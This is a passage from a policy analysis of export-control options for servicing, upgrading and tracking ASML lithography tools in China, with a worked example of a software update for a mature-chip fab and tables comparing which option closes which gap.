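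Licence conditions would close the gap on upgrades for newly licensed tools and help to prevent unauthorised servicing. Older machines are harder to cover, but governments could attach conditions to the next part or service the owner needs. For example, the Dutch government could require a fab to accept a limit on overlay and an annual check before allowing ASML to send a lens for a 1980i sold in 2021. The replacement-parts exception in the eCFR works in a related way, because a condition in the original licence can require a new licence for every later replacement.

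A fab could evade the conditions by keeping two sets of logs, or by accepting a lens and then ignoring its promises. The main penalty would be refusing to supply the next part, so the conditions would weaken as the fab found other suppliers. They would work best for lasers, optics and software, which few other companies can supply.

### Parts matched to a serial number

Officials could go further and license important parts only for a particular machine. A replacement wafer stage would carry the serial number of the tool it was for, and the supplier would have to recover the old stage before sending another. This would make it harder for a permitted fab to order spares for a restricted one, and would expose an attempt to fit a 2000i stage to a 1980i.

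Much of this resembles existing American law. Under the eCFR, a supplier using the replacement-parts exception may replace parts only one for one, and the old part must go back to the supplier or be destroyed. The exception does not allow new stocks of spares, but the supplier can replace authorised spares as the fab uses them.

BIS has also tried counting components. When a supplier sends high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI processors, to certain packaging plants in China, BIS requires it to compare the number of units sent with the number returned in finished products. A difference of more than 1 per cent is a red flag, which the supplier must resolve or report within 60 days. If 350 immersion tools each used one laser chamber a year, up to three chambers a year could go missing under the same tolerance without a report.

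The best parts to track are expensive, few in number and hard to copy, such as light sources and optics. Tracking every seal and cable would cost far more than it was worth.

Lawful fabs could still get parts quickly if ASML kept a shared stock in China and recorded the machine's number when it fitted each part. The fabs would lose some freedom to swap parts between their own machines, and independent repair firms would depend more on ASML. Customers might reasonably suspect that the rule protected ASML's service business as well as national security.

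The weakest point is proof of destruction. BIS tells exporters to get a statement from the customer describing how it will dispose of the old part. That may be enough for a worn pump, but a fab that planned to repair a laser chamber and use it elsewhere could easily sign such a statement. Requiring the return of important parts would be safer. Neither method would control parts from dismantled machines or stocks already in China.

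Fedasiuk and Torres support controls on vital components in general. The proposal to match each part to a machine's serial number is this report's own and builds on these American rules.

### General licences for ordinary fabs and safety work

A general licence gives standing permission to anyone who meets its terms. Officials could use one to let toolmakers repair machines at foreign-owned fabs, and at Chinese fabs that make only older chips, without applying each time, provided that the work does not improve the machines and the toolmaker keeps records. The licence would not close any gap itself, but it would make stricter rules elsewhere easier to bear.

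Ordinary fabs are hard to separate from advanced ones when they stand side by side. BIS treats a physical connection between two buildings as a red flag if one makes advanced chips and the connection allows them to share production. The stricter end-use rule then applies to both buildings unless the exporter can show that the second does not make advanced chips. A general licence could use the same test, which would exclude a fab joined to an advanced one by a wafer bridge.

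Safety work should have its own licence, available at every fab. It should cover work to stop a leak, make a laser safe or repair a system that protects staff. To prevent abuse, the licence could let engineers make a machine safe but require separate permission to restart production. But repairing a safety switch may be enough to get the machine running again, and no rule can prevent that. Officials could accept a few such cases and require a report within days of each visit, so that they would notice if one fab claimed a safety emergency every month.

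A fab could also qualify honestly and change its products later. The duty to report such a change within one business day would help only if the supplier found out about it. Officials could add an annual renewal, which would force the supplier to check what the fab is making.

The exception for restricted fabs and the MATCH Act's exemption for foreign-owned ones already contain parts of this scheme. Extending it to mature fabs and safety repairs is this report's own analysis.

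### A register of resold tools

American law can cover the resale of an American machine inside China, but Dutch law generally has no equivalent. The Netherlands and Japan could make registering each machine a condition of new licences. The owner would report each sale or move, and toolmakers would check the register before servicing a machine or selling parts for it.

Such a register would help suppliers act on another of BIS's red flags. If a supplier does not know whether an item had the American or foreign licence it needed, it must resolve that doubt before servicing, installing or upgrading the item. A second-hand machine may have passed through two dealers, neither of whom kept the papers. A register would at least let the supplier see where the machine had been and who had reported owning it.

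Governments could register only immersion tools with modest effort, because China has received about 343 of them. Registering every dry lithography and etching tool as well would burden a large and mostly harmless second-hand trade, and many older machines have incomplete records.

A Chinese company could evade the register by moving a machine without reporting it, or by leaving the machine in place and selling the subsidiary that owned it. The register would therefore be almost useless except against owners who still wanted the maker's service. The House Select Committee's proposal that toolmakers sell only to final users would complement the register.

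### Monitoring through the maker's connection

Visits by American inspectors are slow to arrange and may not show what a machine has been making. The maker's remote connection could provide better evidence. A licence could require an immersion tool to regularly report to ASML its location, the number of wafers processed, its measured overlay and the serial numbers of its main parts. ASML would give the government a summary, and an independent auditor would check a sample.

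The most revealing evidence would be the number of exposures for each layer. The software that runs the tool tracks masks and wafers, so its logs could show whether a fab was exposing many layers three or four times, which a 28-nanometre fab would have little reason to do. But some memory makers also use multi-patterning, and a fab could spread the exposures over several machines to make each log look ordinary. The data would therefore be a reason to ask questions but would rarely prove a violation by themselves.

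Lawful customers would object strongly, because exposure records can reveal how a company makes its chips. They might accept a system that sent only totals, or one that raised an alert when a machine passed an agreed limit. China's 2021 Data Security Law is another obstacle. It forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval, which Beijing would have little reason to grant.

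A fab could disconnect the tool or send false data. The licence could require ASML to stop servicing a machine that had been offline for more than, say, 30 days without a good reason. That threat works only while ASML is allowed to service the machine. A government that bans all servicing gives up this source of information, so it has to choose between letting the machines degrade and monitoring them.

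Under the exception for restricted fabs, the supplier must confirm each year what its equipment is doing, which is a simple form of monitoring. For some other items, including certain explosives detectors, rules in the eCFR require exporters to record the type of repair, the location of the machine and what happened to the old part. BIS can ask for these records at any time. A live connection to a lithography tool could also be used for monitoring, though this is our own suggestion.

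### Informants and licensing staff

Most of these rules would create records and promises that someone has to check. Congress could fund more BIS staff, including engineers who understand lithography, and offer informants a share of any penalty. Both changes would make violations easier to find, though neither would close a gap in the law. More staff could also decide lawful applications faster, so hiring them is one of the few options that would help exporters.

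Rewards for informants suit export cases because the best evidence is often inside a company. BIS relied partly on internal emails in the Applied Materials case. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. At those rates, an informant in the Applied case could have received between $25 million and $76 million.

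However, informants can only report breaches, and much of the servicing that concerns Washington is lawful. Rewards would not stop a Dutch engineer from legally recalibrating a Dutch machine. Staff at Chinese fabs would also run serious risks if they gave information to a foreign government, so rewards would work best inside toolmakers, parts dealers and service firms outside China. BIS would need staff to sort out some false reports from competitors and angry former employees.

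The June text of the MATCH Act includes a channel for companies and the public to confidentially help officials identify important tools and fabs, but offers no reward for doing so.

### A shared allied rule on technical assistance

If the Netherlands, Japan and the United States each restricted the same work by their own companies, Washington would have less reason to claim authority over foreign engineers. That would answer the Dutch objection to the MATCH Act's reach, but the Dutch government might still reject such a rule on economic grounds.

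In Europe, lawmakers could add the production of advanced chips to the weapons-related uses that already trigger the EU's licence requirement for technical assistance.

That would not be enough by itself. The present rule applies only to tools on the EU's common list, which leaves out the 1980i, and it exempts the minimum help needed to repair a tool that left with an export licence. Unless lawmakers changed both provisions, the new rule would not cover the 1980i and would exempt routine repairs to the licensed 2050i, which is more capable. Japan would need a separate change, because its controls cover technical information but apparently not repairs in which the engineer shares no such information.

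A shared rule would close the servicing and remote-access gaps for engineers from allied countries. Mature fabs would lose little, since the requirement would apply only to advanced production. But ASML could still use its Chinese employees, because European law generally does not cover help they give inside China. To close that gap, governments would have to control the parts, software and remote advice those employees receive from the company's headquarters in Veldhoven.

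CNAS wants allies to stop maintaining immersion tools in China and would add South Korea and Germany, which supplies the optics, to the group. It admits that the costs would fall unevenly, since allied toolmakers would lose sales while American chipmakers and AI companies faced less Chinese competition. That is a good argument for compensation, which CNAS does not propose. The June MATCH Act text at least requires officials to assess what further incentives allies might need. The specific changes to European and Japanese law described here are original analysis.

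### A software update for a mature-chip fab

Suppose a Chinese-owned fab that makes only 28-nanometre chips bought a 1980i in 2021. A software fault keeps stopping the machine, and ASML has an update that fixes it. The update also improves overlay from 1.6 to 1.4 nanometres, which is below the 1.50 limit. The fab wants the fix and says it has no use for the better overlay.

Under present law, the Dutch government would probably require a licence for ASML's software and decide the case on its merits. If the software were American, the supplier could not use the exception for updates. According to the eCFR, that exception covers only error corrections that are sent to the company that received the original software and do not enhance what the software can do. The supplier would then have to check the control list to see whether it needed a licence.

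| Rule | Likely decision |
|---|---|
| The three proposals from Fedasiuk and Torres | Refuse the whole update if the 1980i is above the performance limit, as they clearly intend |
| Reclassification after an upgrade | Require the licence that a new 1.4-nanometre machine would need |
| Servicing as a controlled activity | Refuse under the April Senate bill; require a licence under the June House text, with no clear policy on granting it |
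| Narrower servicing law | Allow the fix, but presume denial for the better overlay |
| Conditions on the tool | Allow a version that keeps overlay above 1.50 nanometres |
| Serial-numbered parts | Does not decide the case, though a key could restrict the update to this machine |
| General licence for mature fabs | Allow the fix alone |
| Resale register | Allow ASML to proceed only if the machine is where the register shows it |
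| Monitoring | Does not decide the case, but officials could allow the full update and watch how the fab used it |
| Informants and more staff | No change in the answer, but probably a faster one |
| Shared rule on assistance | Allow an engineer to install it, because the fab makes no advanced chips; the software itself still needs any licence that other rules require |

For this fab, the best answer is for ASML to send the fix under a general licence and lock the better overlay until officials approve it. But ASML would have to test and maintain another version of its software, and a determined fab might remove the lock.

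Sometimes a repair cannot be separated from an upgrade. If the machine is stopping because its method of correcting alignment is poor, a better method would both fix the fault and improve overlay. Officials would then have to judge the update by its result. If overlay improved only from 1.7 to 1.6 nanometres, within the machine's original specification, they could treat the update as a repair. If overlay improved from 1.6 to 1.4, they could approve the update with monitoring or refuse it, depending on how confident they were that the fab would keep making 28-nanometre chips.

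### Which option closes which gap?

The table assumes that governments apply each rule to tools already in China wherever they have the power to do so.

| Option | Servicing | Upgrades | Remote access | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countrywide denial of new tools | No | No | No | Fedasiuk and Torres; MATCH Act sponsors |
| Control by capability, including after modification | Partly | Largely, if someone measures the tool | Partly | Fedasiuk and Torres; reclassification is original analysis |
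| Servicing as a controlled activity | Largely, for companies with business abroad | Partly | Largely, for the same companies | MATCH Act sponsors; the narrower version is original analysis |
| Conditions that stay with the tool | Partly | Largely, for owners who accept them | Partly | Existing BIS practice; wider use is original analysis |
| Serial-numbered parts | Parts only | Partly | No | Original analysis |
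| General licences | No, but they protect lawful repairs | No | No, but they protect lawful support | Partly existing law; otherwise original analysis |
| Resale register | Partly, for diverted tools | Slightly | No | Original analysis |
| Monitoring through the maker | No, and it depends on continued servicing | Detects some | Creates a record | Original analysis |
| Rewards and more staff | Enforcement only | Enforcement only | Enforcement only | Original analysis |
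| Shared allied rule on assistance | Largely, for allied engineers | Partly | Largely, for allied engineers | CNAS and Fedasiuk and Torres in outline; the legal changes are original analysis |
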